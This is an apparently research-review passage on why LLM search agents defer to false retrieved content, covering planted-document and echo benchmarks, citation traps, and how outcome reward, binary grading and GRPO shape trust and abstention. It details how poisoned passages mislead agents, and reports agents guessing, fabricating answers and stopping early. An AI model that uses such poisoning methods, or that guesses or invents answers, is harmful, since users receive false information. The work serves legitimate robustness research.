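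People could answer the questions using the same search tool, scoring 98% without the planted article and 93% with it. However, they answered only 50 questions from one of the worlds and had a more explicit warning that some articles might be plausible but false.

In the Synthetic Web example, several articles state the true answer outright. The answer is harder to find in *DRNoise* (Nie, Yang and colleagues, 2026). For example, an agent might have to find which supplier held a current safety certificate on March 31, 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No document states the answer, so the agent has to work it out from certificate entries and shipping records. Two separate sets of records lead to the same supplier, Brindle Components. The researchers then added a short trade review that falsely names Orison Fabrication and changed nothing else. They built 100 such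 tasks and ran each model three times with and without the false document.

| Model | Accuracy without the false document | Accuracy with it | Solved tasks that switched to the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

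The last column is the most informative because it counts only tasks the same model had solved without the false document. Qwen3-32B had solved few tasks without it, so its smaller drop is not evidence of resistance.

GPT-5.4's searches help explain the drop. It found at least one true record in every task, but with the false document present it averaged 4.5 searches instead of 7.1 and collected a complete set of records in 16 tasks instead of 45. When the researchers skipped the search and put all the original records into the prompt, GPT-5.4 solved all 100 tasks, and 91 when they also included the false document. It could weigh the records against the false claim when it had them all, so much of the failure came from stopping once it had found a direct answer. But Nie and colleagues also describe runs in which the agent gave the false answer after retrieving records that refuted it.

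The agent was somewhat sensitive to sources. When the false claim appeared in an anonymous forum post, GPT-5.4 switched its answer on 54.3% of the tasks it had solved, compared with 84.0% for the trade review and 82.7% for an official audit report. The forum post was also worded more hesitantly, so the difference may not be due to the source alone. A general instruction to verify evidence raised the number of correct answers from 12 to 28 out of 100. Instructions to check summaries against underlying records raised it to 67 and 64, but these described the exact trap the researchers had set, and an agent on the open web would seldom get such a specific hint.

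Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, varied the proportion of false evidence. Five models used ten retrieved passages to judge whether claims from a collection of 150 fact-checked statements were true. Excluding abstentions, the models gave the wrong verdict 7.9% of the time with no false passages, 40.2% with one, 55.8% with three and 57.9% with five. Most of the increase came from the first false passage, with the other nine untouched. The models do not appear to have weighed the passages against one another, since additional false passages should then have raised the error rate more than they did.

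Writing style also mattered. Passages in the neutral tone of a news agency misled the models 54.8% of the time, compared with 42.4% for formal, citation-heavy prose and 36.9% for hesitant rumor. Zhan and colleagues also found that models wrongly rejected true claims more often when the wording was cautious ("results suggest") than when it was confident (14.5% versus 6.8%). Cautious wording did not help them catch false claims. The samples were small, but a reader who treats cautious wording as a sign of falsehood will misjudge many scientific claims.

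The same researchers planted fake papers in a citation database, with references that led agents in circles. Resistance to false passages did not predict resistance to these traps. A low error rate can also mean that an agent hardly used its tools. Llama-3 entered a trap in only 5.6% of runs, but it used the database properly in just 8 of 450 runs and entered a trap in 7 of those 8.

Newer models did better on the false passages. In a smaller repeat, five models from 2025 and 2026 gave wrong verdicts an average of 42.5% of the time with five false passages, compared with 58.4% for the original five models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, at 26.3%. The newer models still entered the citation traps in 72.7% of runs.

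### Whether tool results carry special authority

Agents might trust these results because they come from a tool, or because they would trust any text supplied with the task. Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, tested these explanations on Claude Opus 5. The model had to give the color code of a made-up item or abstain. In the key trials, the conversation contained a wrong code and no sign that it was wrong.

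In the first experiment, the model gave the wrong code in 14 of 24 trials when that code appeared in a tool result. It never did so in the 22 usable trials where the code appeared in an earlier message from the model's side of the conversation. In a repeat four days later, the counts were 7 of 24 and 0 of 24. At this point, the model appeared to give tool results special authority.

In a third experiment, Bronder told the model in advance to expect two records, one as a tool result and one as ordinary text in the user's message, and to inspect both. The model gave the wrong code in 57 of 60 trials when the tool result stated it and in all 60 when the plain text did. The false code therefore did not have to come from a tool to mislead the model. In the versions that misled it, the task presented the text as a record to consult.

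Labeling the record as unverified did not help in the first experiment. When the tool result carried extra fields, including a status of "unchecked", the model still gave the wrong code in 15 of 24 trials, and its correct answers on trials with a true record fell from 11 of 12 to 3 of 12. In a separate run with a reliable checking tool, the model used the tool in all 144 conversations and never gave a wrong code. The task wording also differed in that run, so the tool may not fully explain the result.

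Bronder does not treat these results as evidence that the model believed the records. The model had no reason to think they were false, and repeating them may have been the most sensible way to complete an artificial task. The experiments used one model and one kind of question.

Yang and colleagues made a similar comparison with six models. The models adopted 75.4% of false search results when they came from the tool, 77.4% when the user pasted them into a message and 82.7% when they appeared under the heading "Context", so they were no more likely to adopt false results that came from the search tool. But they adopted 40.2% of the code executor's false numbers and only 1.8% when a user stated the same numbers. The prompt in the tool condition told models to use the executor, whereas models that got a number from a user could work out the answer themselves. The 40.2% may therefore reflect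 obedience to that instruction as much as trust in the tool.

### Chatbots and real propaganda

All these studies used falsehoods that researchers had planted. NPR, the American public broadcaster, and NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, instead asked popular chatbots and search engines questions based on false narratives that China, Iran and Russia had spread. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and were less likely than the search engines to spread them uncritically. AI summaries shown above search results did worse.

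This is evidence against the idea that AI systems repeat whatever they find. It is still compatible with the high adoption rates, because the falsehoods were of different kinds. State propaganda tends to attract published rebuttals, which a chatbot may have learned in training or find alongside the original claim. A newly planted answer has no rebuttals, and in Yang and colleagues' search test the correct answer was missing too. The comparison also differs, since a chatbot can do better than a page of search results and still be more trusting than an ideal reasoner would be.

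The propaganda test is closer to what users encounter in practice. How often users get false answers depends on both the adoption rate and how often real searches return false results, and none of the planted-result studies measured the latter.

### Why these results do not identify a cause

Every model in these tests was a finished product, trained on a vast body of text, then on examples of how to follow instructions, and in many cases through reinforcement learning with or without tools. Any of these stages could have produced the behavior. Shah and Ozgur suggest that instruction tuning taught models to read the top result and answer, and Bronder lists the developer's training in tool use among several possible explanations. Neither source tested these explanations. Models trusted pasted search results as much as those from a tool. This makes it plausible that the behavior began before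 training with tools, because a model can learn to answer from a supplied document without using a search engine.

Yang and colleagues tested Qwen3-235B with and without extended reasoning, which is the closest available comparison to a matched pair. The reasoning version adopted 57.7% of plausible false search results and 19.2% of false calculations, compared with 75.7% and 37.9% for the other version. But the two versions may differ in their training as well as in how long they reason, and nothing indicates that the difference between them is search training. Yang and colleagues also trained several open models on false results (see "Putting false and failing results into training"), but they started with finished models and were looking for a remedy. To trace excessive trust to reinforcement learning with search, researchers would have to give the same false results to one model before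 and after that training.

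## Why rewarding correct answers could teach trust

According to a simple argument, outcome reward alone would teach a search agent to trust its tools. Yang and colleagues give a short version in *EchoSpec*, where they argue that training on a clean corpus rewards an agent for answering from the first passage that states an answer, and that no training question rewards it for searching further. The full argument has four premises.

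1. During training, the first passage that states an answer usually agrees with the answer key.
2. A further check costs effort and rarely changes the score.
3. A wrong answer and an abstention score the same.
4. Training strengthens whatever earned a reward.

If sources hardly vary in reliability during training, the agent has no reason to make its trust depend on reliability. It could learn to answer from the first passage that states an answer, which would amount to credulity.

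### How often the first passage is right

The first premise largely holds for Search-R1 and agents trained the same way, because many of the reference answers come from the same unaltered encyclopedia as the passages. Searches often return irrelevant passages, but the agent learns from them to search again, not to doubt a passage that does answer the question.

An agent that believes unsupported statements answers more questions correctly on such a corpus. When Yang and colleagues added eight short passages that stated the right answer to a question without supporting evidence, the accuracy of three Qwen models and a Search-R1 agent rose from 17–26% to 48–57%. An agent that demanded evidence before believing these passages would have lost part of that gain.

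Wikipedia contains errors, but they give the agent little practice in justified doubt. If an article gives the wrong year for a battle, the answer key probably gives the wrong year too, and an agent that answers with the right year scores 0. Clean training can therefore fail to reward justified doubt and even penalize it. The premise that training is clean is weaker for agents that train on the open web.

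### When a further check pays

Suppose the agent has found a passage that states an answer. It can give that answer at once or check it first, for example by searching again. Let $q$ be the chance that the passage's answer is wrong, $v$ the chance that a check corrects a wrong answer, $h$ the chance that a check replaces a right answer with a wrong one, and $c$ the penalty for checking, in the same units as the reward.

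An agent that answers at once is right with probability $1-q$. An agent that checks first has a probability of $(1-q)(1-h)$ of starting with a right answer and keeping it, and a probability of $qv$ of starting with a false one and correcting it. After the cost, its expected reward is

$$(1-q)(1-h) + qv - c$$

Subtracting $1-q$ leaves the gain from checking, $qv - (1-q)h - c$. Checking therefore pays when

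$$qv > (1-q)h + c$$

| $q$ | $v$ | $h$ | $c$ | $qv$ | $(1-q)h + c$ | Gain from checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0098 | +0.0002 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.1000 | 0.0080 | +0.0920 |
| 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0100 | 0.0198 | −0.0098 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0200 | 0.0080 | +0.0120 |

If 2% of first results are false, an agent that always checks gets two more answers right per 10,000 questions, compared with 920 more if 20% are false. The smaller gain would be very hard to detect in training. If each question had one rollout that checks and one that doesn't, the average gain would be two standard errors above zero only after about two million questions at the 2% rate, but after about 50 at the 20% rate.

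The penalty $c$ depends on the training recipe. Search-R1 doesn't penalize searches, so $c$ is zero. But it limits the agent to four searches, so a check can use up one that the agent needed for the second half of a question. The term $h$ includes that risk.

Other recipes do penalize checking. *SAAS* (2026), a method for reducing needless searches, lowers the reward of a fully correct rollout for each search beyond the number the question required, since some questions need more searching than others. It estimates that number from the successful rollouts. A rollout that finds the right answer and then confirms it with another search can therefore score lower than one that answers as soon as it finds it.

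Some methods make $c$ negative by rewarding searches. Lin and colleagues list two: ReZero, which rewards each repeated search slightly less than the last, and Pangu DeepDiver, which rewards extra search calls. ReZero gives its reward whether or not the agent had any reason to doubt its first result, so it encourages searching more than it encourages skepticism.

When sources are mostly accurate, later searches seem to change the score only rarely. Xie and colleagues let o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, make a maximum of between 0 and 19 searches. Its accuracy on answerable questions rose sharply with the first search, peaked at about seven and then leveled off, while the computation used per correct response kept rising. The additional searches also did some harm, because the model abstained less often on unanswerable questions as the limit rose. Many of these searches were probably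 meant to find an answer rather than to check one, so the experiment gives only a rough idea of $v$ and $h$.

Checks can also fail when the first result is false. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* found that agents often called a tool more times when its results were false, but still repeated the false results. *EchoSpec* added eight paraphrased copies of a false claim and left the original passage with the right answer in place. Search-R1 switched to the false answer on 69.1% of the questions it had answered correctly without the copies. Forcing it to search three times lowered this only to 55.5%, because the copies crowded the top of the search results. When people copy a false claim this widely, $v$ is low. With $v$ = 0.1, $h$ = 0.01 and no penalty for checking, checking raises the expected reward only if more than 9% of first results are false.

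### Why binary grading rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare language models to students who guess in exams because a blank earns nothing. They define a binary grader as one that scores every response 0 or 1 and every abstention 0, and prove that abstaining is never the best response to it, whatever the model believes about the answer. As with Search-R1's exact-match reward, a guess can't score lower than an abstention and might score higher. This holds even when a model's searches find nothing convincing.

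Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks use binary grading. The other, WildBench, can give partial credit for "I don't know". Vempala, in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extends the argument from benchmarks to the later stages of training, which penalize "I don't know" as much as an error. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) notes that the leading search agents mostly train on a binary outcome reward. Most current training therefore scores wrong answers and abstentions the same, as the argument assumes.

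An agent can, however, repeat a page's answer without trusting it. Suppose it finds one page that states an answer, judges that answer 10% likely to be right and has no other candidate. Repeating the answer earns 0.1 on average, while abstaining earns 0. The agent doubts the page as much as it should, but its response looks the same as a credulous agent's. If it also had its own answer that it considered 30% likely to be right, it would expect to earn more by giving that one.

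Binary grading can therefore explain why agents seldom abstain, and it gives them no reason to warn the user about a doubtful answer. But it doesn't explain why agents replace correct answers they already know with false ones from a tool, because it still rewards choosing the answer that is more likely to be correct.

A penalty for wrong answers would raise the confidence a model needs before guessing improves its expected score. Kalai and colleagues show that if a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one loses $t/(1-t)$, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the model's confidence is above $t$. A penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 50%, and a penalty of 9 puts it at 90%. Binary grading has no penalty, so its threshold is zero.

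### What training strengthens

GRPO strengthens a behavior only if it scores better than the alternatives tried on the same question, so a behavior can earn a reward without being strengthened.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, express this as an equation. They call any measurable property of a model's answers a trait. For a trait that depends only on the prompt and the answer, the change in its average level over one training step is

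$$\Delta T = \text{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

where $s$ is the answer's score for the trait and $\omega$ is the factor by which the step changed that answer's probability. If the answers that gained probability tend to have the trait, the trait spreads, even if it did nothing to earn the reward. The formula is a case of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average value of a trait.

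Training can reinforce believing a passage without reinforcing skipping a check. Suppose the model cannot answer a question alone, and four of eight rollouts adopt the passage's correct answer while the other four keep the model's own wrong one. The first four have an advantage of +1 and the others −1, so training strengthens adoption. If all eight adopt the correct answer but four check it first, all eight score 1 and every advantage is zero, so the update favors neither checking nor skipping the check.

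On clean data, rewarding correct answers directly strengthens an agent's habit of believing the passages it retrieves. It discourages checking only when checks carry a penalty or turn right answers into wrong ones, but otherwise it does little to preserve checking. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) describes a related problem in which search agents can earn the full reward for a right answer even if they ignored some of the question's conditions or made up a fact that happened to be true.

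Trained agents often do stop searching early. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (2025) used a new benchmark, SeekBench, to study 28,493 records of agents at work. Agents trained by reinforcement learning were good at gathering evidence but weak at reasoning about it. According to *DoGBench* (2026), which cites SeekBench, such agents answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of the records evaluated. That figure alone doesn't show that training caused the habit.

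Soubki and colleagues came closer to testing the cause, although they used hints from a user instead of tool results. They trained a model with half a billion parameters on arithmetic questions with four options. Each prompt included a suggested answer, such as "My guess is B". In different runs, the hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. They then gave the model 512 questions with wrong hints and checked whether its answers changed when they swapped one wrong hint for another.

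When the hints were right 10% or 25% of the time, they had almost no effect on the model's answers by the end of training. At 50%, the model ended up following nearly every wrong hint in one of three runs. At both 75% and 90%, this happened in two of three runs. The reward was the same in every run, so the accuracy of the hints during training evidently affected whether the model learned to follow them.

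Copying was a poor strategy for the run with 50% accurate hints. A model that always copies such hints is right half the time, while models trained without hints learned to answer 99% of the questions correctly. The model probably kept copying because GRPO gives no learning signal on a question when all eight rollouts copy the same hint, so the model can no longer learn that working out the sum would have been better. With only three runs per setting, the exact proportions mean little, but the experiment shows that rewarding correct answers can produce a habit of copying.

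The starting model also matters. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* uses a simplified simulation to illustrate "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which training most strengthens behaviors that are already common. In another simulation, *Physics of RL* finds that a way of reasoning that starts out rarer can still become dominant if the training tasks are more varied. Doubt about tool results may be rare at the start, so whether it becomes common depends on how training affects rare behaviors.

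### The key-and-hammer experiments

In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) studied this in a game where they could calculate the best decision exactly. An obstacle, such as a locked chest, blocks the agent's way out of a room. Two tools, such as a key and a hammer, lie beside the obstacle. The agent gets a reward of 1 if it leaves within a step limit and 0 if it doesn't.

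In the normal version of the game, the key opens the chest 80% of the time and the hammer does nothing. In the changed version, the hammer opens the chest and the key never does. Every failed attempt returns the word "nothing", so the agent cannot tell whether the key failed by chance or the game has changed.

Let $\nu$ be the share of games that follow the changed version. After $k$ failures of the key, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the game has changed as

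$$\pi(k) = \frac{\nu}{\nu + (1-\nu)\,0.2^k}$$

The 0.2 is the chance that a working key fails through bad luck. With $\nu$ = 0.05, the probability $\pi$ that the key can't work rises from 5% to 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. If the agent has one attempt left, the key works with probability $0.8(1-\pi)$ and the hammer with probability $\pi$. The hammer is better once $\pi$ is above 0.8/1.8, or about 44%, so the ideal agent tries the key twice and then switches to the hammer.

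The researchers first trained small language models from scratch on 9 million games by a scripted player, who chose the hammer with probability $\pi(k)$. The models closely matched these probabilities. With $\nu$ = 0.05, they chose the hammer with a probability of 22% after one failure and 56% after two. The researchers then trained the models with a version of GRPO and an outcome reward.

| Share of games that change | Failures of the key | Probability that the game has changed | Chance of choosing the hammer before | Chance after |
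|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 21% | 22% | 10% |
| 5% | 2 | 57% | 56% | 77% |
| 30% | 1 | 68% | 67% | 84% |

Training made the models use the hammer less where the key was the better choice and more where the hammer was. It did not make them favor the key in every case, even though most winning games used it. Training closed between 74% and 95% of the gap in reward between the starting models and the best possible policy. The models' choices no longer matched the probabilities, because the reward depended on choosing the better tool and not on reporting how likely it was to work.

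This result counts against the simplest version of the argument, that outcome reward always strengthens trust in a source that is usually right. If a model sometimes doubts the source when it should, training can make it do so more often.

The outcome changed when switching in time was rare. The researchers added games by a second player, who tried the key four times before switching, which was too late to win under the step limits used in training. By varying the mixture, they set the frequency of switching after two failures anywhere from 1 in 23 decisions to 1 in 23,000. They ran the same reinforcement learning on ten starting models at each of seven levels of rarity, with groups of 4, 16 or 64 attempts.

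At the highest frequency, 21 of 30 runs "took off", meaning they learned to switch at more than half of the nine test obstacles. At frequencies of 1 in 232 decisions or lower, none of 90 runs did. In those 90 runs, training also reduced the small probability the models gave the hammer by between a quarter and a half. The models hardly ever tried the hammer, and they kept winning games with the key.

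Of the 210 runs, 138 did not learn to switch tools on any of the nine obstacles, 53 learned to switch on all nine, and 19 learned to switch on only some. The successful runs seem to have learned a general rule of trying the other tool after the usual one fails. In one run, the model never tried the other tool on a particular obstacle during training, yet its probability of switching on that obstacle rose by 93 percentage points.

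### Counting the groups that succeed

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could predict which runs would take off by using the starting model, before training, to calculate the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switches to the right tool and succeeds. With about 10 such groups, one run in ten took off. The odds were even with about 35, and nine in ten runs took off with about 80.

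The number of groups mattered more than the number of attempts. Nine of ten runs took off when their 102,400 attempts were split into groups of 4, but only one of ten did when the same number was split into groups of 256. Once one attempt in a group has succeeded with the hammer, a second success adds little. Repeating problems also helped. One of ten runs took off when the researchers presented 400 problems once, and all ten did when they presented the same problems eight times.

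Runs could learn even a rare switch with more training. At the 1-in-232 level, no run had succeeded, but when the researchers used four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned it, close to the 15.1 predicted from the count. The count also worked under twelve changes to the training recipe, although some of these raised the number of groups a run needed. Dividing the advantage by the standard deviation, as ordinary GRPO does, raised that number by about half.

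The same calculation can illustrate how a search agent might learn distrust. The figures below are assumptions, and the threshold of 35 comes from tiny models in an artificial game. Suppose training contains $M$ groups of $n$ rollouts each, a share $f$ of the groups receives a false result, and each rollout in those groups has a probability $w$ of distrusting the result and giving the right answer. The expected number of successful groups is

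$$M f \left(1-(1-w)^n\right)$$

If 2% of 10,000 groups receive a false result, the agent has 200 chances to learn distrust. If $w$ is 1%, a group of eight rollouts contains at least one success with probability $1 - 0.99^8$, or 7.7%, so about 15 of the 200 groups would contain one. If 10% of the groups receive a false result, the count rises to about 77.

| Groups with a false result | Chance that a rollout distrusts it and wins | Expected successful groups | Chance of take-off in the game |
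|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.1% | 1.6 | under 1% |
| 2% | 1% | 15 | 18% |
| 2% | 2.4% | 35 | about 50% |
| 10% | 1% | 77 | 89% |

The last column applies the curve that Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues fitted to their own runs, so it is not a forecast for search agents. The table does suggest that distrust would be easier to learn if false results were added to training or if the starting model already doubted some of them. Yang and colleagues similarly argue in *EchoSpec* that reinforcement learning can strengthen only behavior that the model sometimes produces, and their starting models rarely searched past the false claims in their first results.

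The comparison between the game and web search has an important weakness, which is that a failed key is a visible sign of trouble, while a false search result may look exactly like a true one. An agent that can't tell them apart can distrust false results only by distrusting true ones too. If 2% of results are false, this distrust would be misplaced 98% of the time, and the many groups with true results could suppress it before the few cases where it helped had any effect.

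The models were also small, with at most 85 million parameters. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues tried the game on OLMo-3-7B, an open model trained on ordinary text, but it won only 60% of normal games, mostly because it made invalid moves, and was too unreliable for them to train by reinforcement learning. When they tested single decisions, the model switched after one failure 95% of the time if it associated the obstacle and tool weakly, and 74% if it associated them strongly. Post-training had made the model switch more often after a failure, but that training included other methods besides reinforcement learning.

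### When the same reward teaches distrust

The most serious objection to the argument is that outcome reward also rewards justified distrust. An agent that rejects a false passage and answers correctly scores 1, while an agent that repeats the passage scores 0. Training should therefore teach agents to doubt their tools when doing so improves the answer. The key-and-hammer models learned to abandon a tool that usually worked, and the arithmetic models learned to ignore hints that were usually wrong. Jin and colleagues' search agent likewise stopped searching when its search engine returned random passages.

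The objection holds only under certain conditions. Training must include enough false results, and the answer key must not contain the same errors. The agent also needs a way to reach the right answer, from its own knowledge or from another source, because under binary grading it gains nothing by doubting a passage and then abstaining. Finally, in some rollouts the agent must already doubt false results and earn the reward, often enough for training to strengthen the habit.

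An agent would gain much more from checking if it could see signs that a page was unreliable. Suppose 5% of pages have a warning sign, such as an anonymous author, and 30.5% of those pages are false, compared with 0.5% of the others, so that 2% of all pages are false. With $v$ = 0.5, $h$ = 0.01 and no penalty for checking, an agent that checks every page gains only 2 correct answers per 10,000 questions, while an agent that checks only the pages with the warning sign gains about 73. Outcome reward can thus favor selective doubt even when false results are uncommon, provided that the signs are informative and the agent can learn to recognize them.

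Training may not teach an agent to seek further evidence, even when that evidence would help a lot. In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models on visual puzzles. In one puzzle, the agent lifts cups to find a hidden object. When two cups remain possible, a guess is right half the time, while lifting one takes little time and settles the question. By the checking inequality, the agent should clearly lift another cup.

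Training with an outcome reward lowered average accuracy across three models and three sets of puzzles, whether it used GRPO or PPO. Sin and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which is the same for a lucky guess as for a well-supported answer and is zero for a careful search that ends in a mistake. Two of the three sets did not appear in training, so part of the decline may reflect poor transfer to new puzzles. Even among answers given with sufficient evidence, only 66% to 92% were correct.

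The starting models often wrote that several answers were still possible and then guessed, much like the agents that questioned a false calculation but reported it anyway. When two cups were left, such a guess received the outcome reward half the time.

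## The same model before and after reinforcement learning

Few researchers have given a model the same false results before and after training it with search. The most direct test is in *EchoSpec*, where Yang and colleagues compared agents trained with the Search-R1 recipe to the same models before that training.

### Copies of a false answer

An echo is a paraphrased copy of a claim that adds no independent evidence. Yang and colleagues took 1,114 multi-hop questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two public collections. For each question, they knew which Wikipedia passage settled it, which they called the primary evidence. They had language models write short passages that stated a plausible wrong answer without support, and added one, three or eight of these echoes to the corpus. They left the primary evidence in place, so an agent could always find it with the right query.

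One question asked when the person William Flannery worked for as an architect entered the publishing business. Wikipedia's article on Flannery names William Randolph Hearst, and its article on Hearst gives the year as 1887. Search-R1 searched once for "William Flannery architect for", received three echoes that gave the year as 1890, and answered 1890 without looking up Hearst.

Deference is the share of a model's correct answers on the clean corpus that change to the false answer once echoes of the false answer are added. Across Search-R1 and three Qwen models with no search training, deference was 29–48% with one echo and 58–66% with eight. Much of the deference therefore existed before any training with search. Model size made little difference. With eight echoes, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model deferred on 63% of questions and the 7-billion-parameter one on 61%.

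Search-R1 deferred most at every number of echoes, by four to five percentage points over its starting model. That gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because the starting model's prompt allowed it to abstain, while Search-R1's official prompt did not mention abstaining. An agent that abstains when it sees the echoes has not switched to the false answer, so the starting model had a way to avoid deferring that Search-R1 lacked.

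The two agents also answered different sets of questions correctly on the clean corpus. Their accuracies imply about 198 correct answers for the starting model and 295 for Search-R1, whose additional correct answers may have been easier to overturn. At these sample sizes, the difference between the two deference rates has a standard error of about 4.5 points, roughly as large as the gap itself. In the paper's main results, the gap is 4 points with one echo and 10 with eight, so only the 10-point gap is clearly larger than sampling error.

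Yang and colleagues ran a control in which Search-R1 used the starting model's prompt and neither agent received the same passage twice. With one echo, Search-R1 deferred on 42.8% of questions and the starting model on 41.0%. The figures were 59.8% and 57.8% with three echoes, and 66.0% and 60.1% with eight. The difference in prompts therefore doesn't explain the whole gap, although hardly any gap remains with one or three echoes.

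The researchers also trained their own agents with an exact-match reward, using the prompt that permits abstention throughout. This is the cleaner comparison. The last column below gives the share of questions on which the agent abstained after the researchers deleted the primary evidence. E5, BGE and BM25 are search engines; the agents trained only with E5.

| Starting model | Search engine | Deference, one echo | Deference, eight echoes | Abstention, evidence deleted |
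|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | E5 | 40.7% → 42.7% | 62.5% → 71.5% | 36.3% → 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | E5 | 41.9% → 35.2% | 58.8% → 67.7% | 49.2% → 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | BGE | 40.8% → 37.6% | 61.7% → 67.7% | 48.5% → 1.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | BM25 | 46.4% → 40.7% | 60.6% → 68.0% | 50.5% → 1.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | E5 | 37.3% → 33.8% | 70.0% → 66.7% | 5.0% → 2.8% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning amplifies deference. Their figures support this for the two Qwen models with eight echoes. But training made the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model less deferential with one echo, and the Llama model slightly less deferential with either one or eight. If an outcome reward simply taught agents to believe what they retrieve, deference should have risen in every case.

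Most of these rows come from a single training run, and the three for Qwen2.5-7B test the same trained model on the same questions. A single run can make the effect of training look larger or smaller than it is, as it could in the key-and-hammer game. Two runs of the Search-R1 recipe on the 7-billion-parameter model gave fairly similar deference at eight echoes, 63% and 69%.

### Why more copies work better

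An agent might defer to eight copies because it counts them as eight independent sources, or because it stops searching before it finds anything that contradicts them. To separate these explanations, Yang and colleagues checked whether the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and two agents trained from it had each retrieved the primary evidence before answering.

Additional echoes mainly reduced how often the agent retrieved the primary evidence, from 53–72% of questions with one echo to 20–31% with eight. When it had retrieved that evidence, it gave the false answer on 27–39% of questions with one echo and 25–34% with eight, which suggests that repetition alone did not make the false answer more persuasive to agents that had seen the evidence. When it hadn't, it gave the false answer on 70–85% of questions with eight echoes.

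Search counts fit this account. Search-R1 averaged 2.49 searches per question on the clean corpus, 1.89 with eight false echoes, and 1.91 with eight echoes of the true answer. The agent apparently stops searching because it has an answer, whether or not that answer is right.

The separation is not perfect. Each search returned only three passages, so an agent that found the primary evidence had not necessarily also seen eight echoes. The questions on which agents found the evidence may also have been easier in other ways. Even after finding the evidence, agents repeated the false answer about three times in ten, and early stopping cannot explain those errors.

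Forcing Search-R1 to search three times helped only modestly against eight echoes but much more against one. In a version that withheld passages the agent had already seen, the forced searches halved its deference to a single echo, from 40.3% to 20.2%. With eight echoes, the agent found the primary evidence about twice as often as before, but its deference stayed above 50%.

An example from MuSiQue suggests that the additional searches did so little because a second search that starts from the false answer tends to find pages that fit it. The question was who wrote the song sung by the performer of *The Story*, and the echoes named Tim Hanseroth instead of the correct answer, Phil Hanseroth. After its first search, Search-R1 searched for "Tim Hanseroth", found that he worked with the singer Brandi Carlile, and gave his name as the answer.

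### What training changed

Early stopping explains why echoes mislead agents in general, but not why eight echoes misled the Qwen model more after training, since the trained model searched more than the starting model. With the BGE search engine, the starting model averaged 1.22 searches on the clean corpus and 1.10 with eight echoes. After exact-match training, it averaged 2.51 and 2.01.

The figures for eight echoes show where the increase came from.

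| Qwen2.5-7B, eight echoes | Before | After exact-match training |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved the primary evidence | 20.1% | 31.2% |
| Gave the false answer after retrieving it | 30.8% | 33.7% |
| Gave the false answer without retrieving it | 69.7% | 81.9% |
| Weighted total | 61.9% | 66.9% |

The total is the average of the two middle rows, weighted by how often the agent retrieved the evidence. If training had changed only the first row, the total would have fallen to about 58%. Training made the agent better at finding the evidence, but this gain was smaller than the increase in false answers when it failed to find any.

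A likely reason for that increase is that exact-match training nearly eliminated abstention. An agent that has seen only echoes and does not abstain must either repeat them or fall back on its own knowledge. Consistent with this, deference to eight echoes rose in the two Qwen models, which had often abstained before training, and fell in the Llama model, which had hardly abstained. Three models are too few to confirm this explanation, and Yang and colleagues do not report how often abstentions turned into false answers.

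Other training runs have narrowed some agents' searches and broadened others'. *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that two agents, AutoRefine and ReSeek, made fewer distinct queries as their training went on. *KARL* (2026) reports that after two rounds of reinforcement learning, agents trained from GLM 4.5 Air, an open model, retrieved 37% more distinct documents on one set of hard questions and 8% more on another.

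The KARL training also sharply reduced the searches that agents made after they had retrieved every document they needed. Dropping these searches makes an agent more efficient when all the documents are accurate, but when some are false, the extra searches could expose a mistake. Nobody has tested the KARL agents with false documents to see whether they lose this protection.

### Lost abstention

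The largest and most consistent change in the *EchoSpec* comparisons is that models abstain far less often after training. In three runs of the Search-R1 recipe, Yang and colleagues found that the abstention rate on questions with deleted evidence fell from 47% to between 3% and 14% within 100 training steps. The starting model and the trained agents had the same permission to abstain.

Abstention also depends heavily on the prompt. The released Search-R1 agent abstained on 0.2% of these questions with its official prompt and on 36.6% when explicitly permitted to abstain. Most of the gap between the 0.2% and the starting model's 49.2% therefore comes from the prompt rather than from training.

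In one test, the researchers removed the passage that gave the football player Colin Kaepernick's preferred childhood nickname. Search-R1 tried three very similar queries and then hedged instead of clearly abstaining, which counted as a wrong answer. The agent trained with exact match made up a plausible nickname.

The starting model could not reliably recognize missing evidence, so training did not destroy that ability. Like every model in the test, it abstained only 5 to 10 points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was available. Some abstentions on answerable questions were still reasonable, because a model that searches about once will often have found nothing useful.

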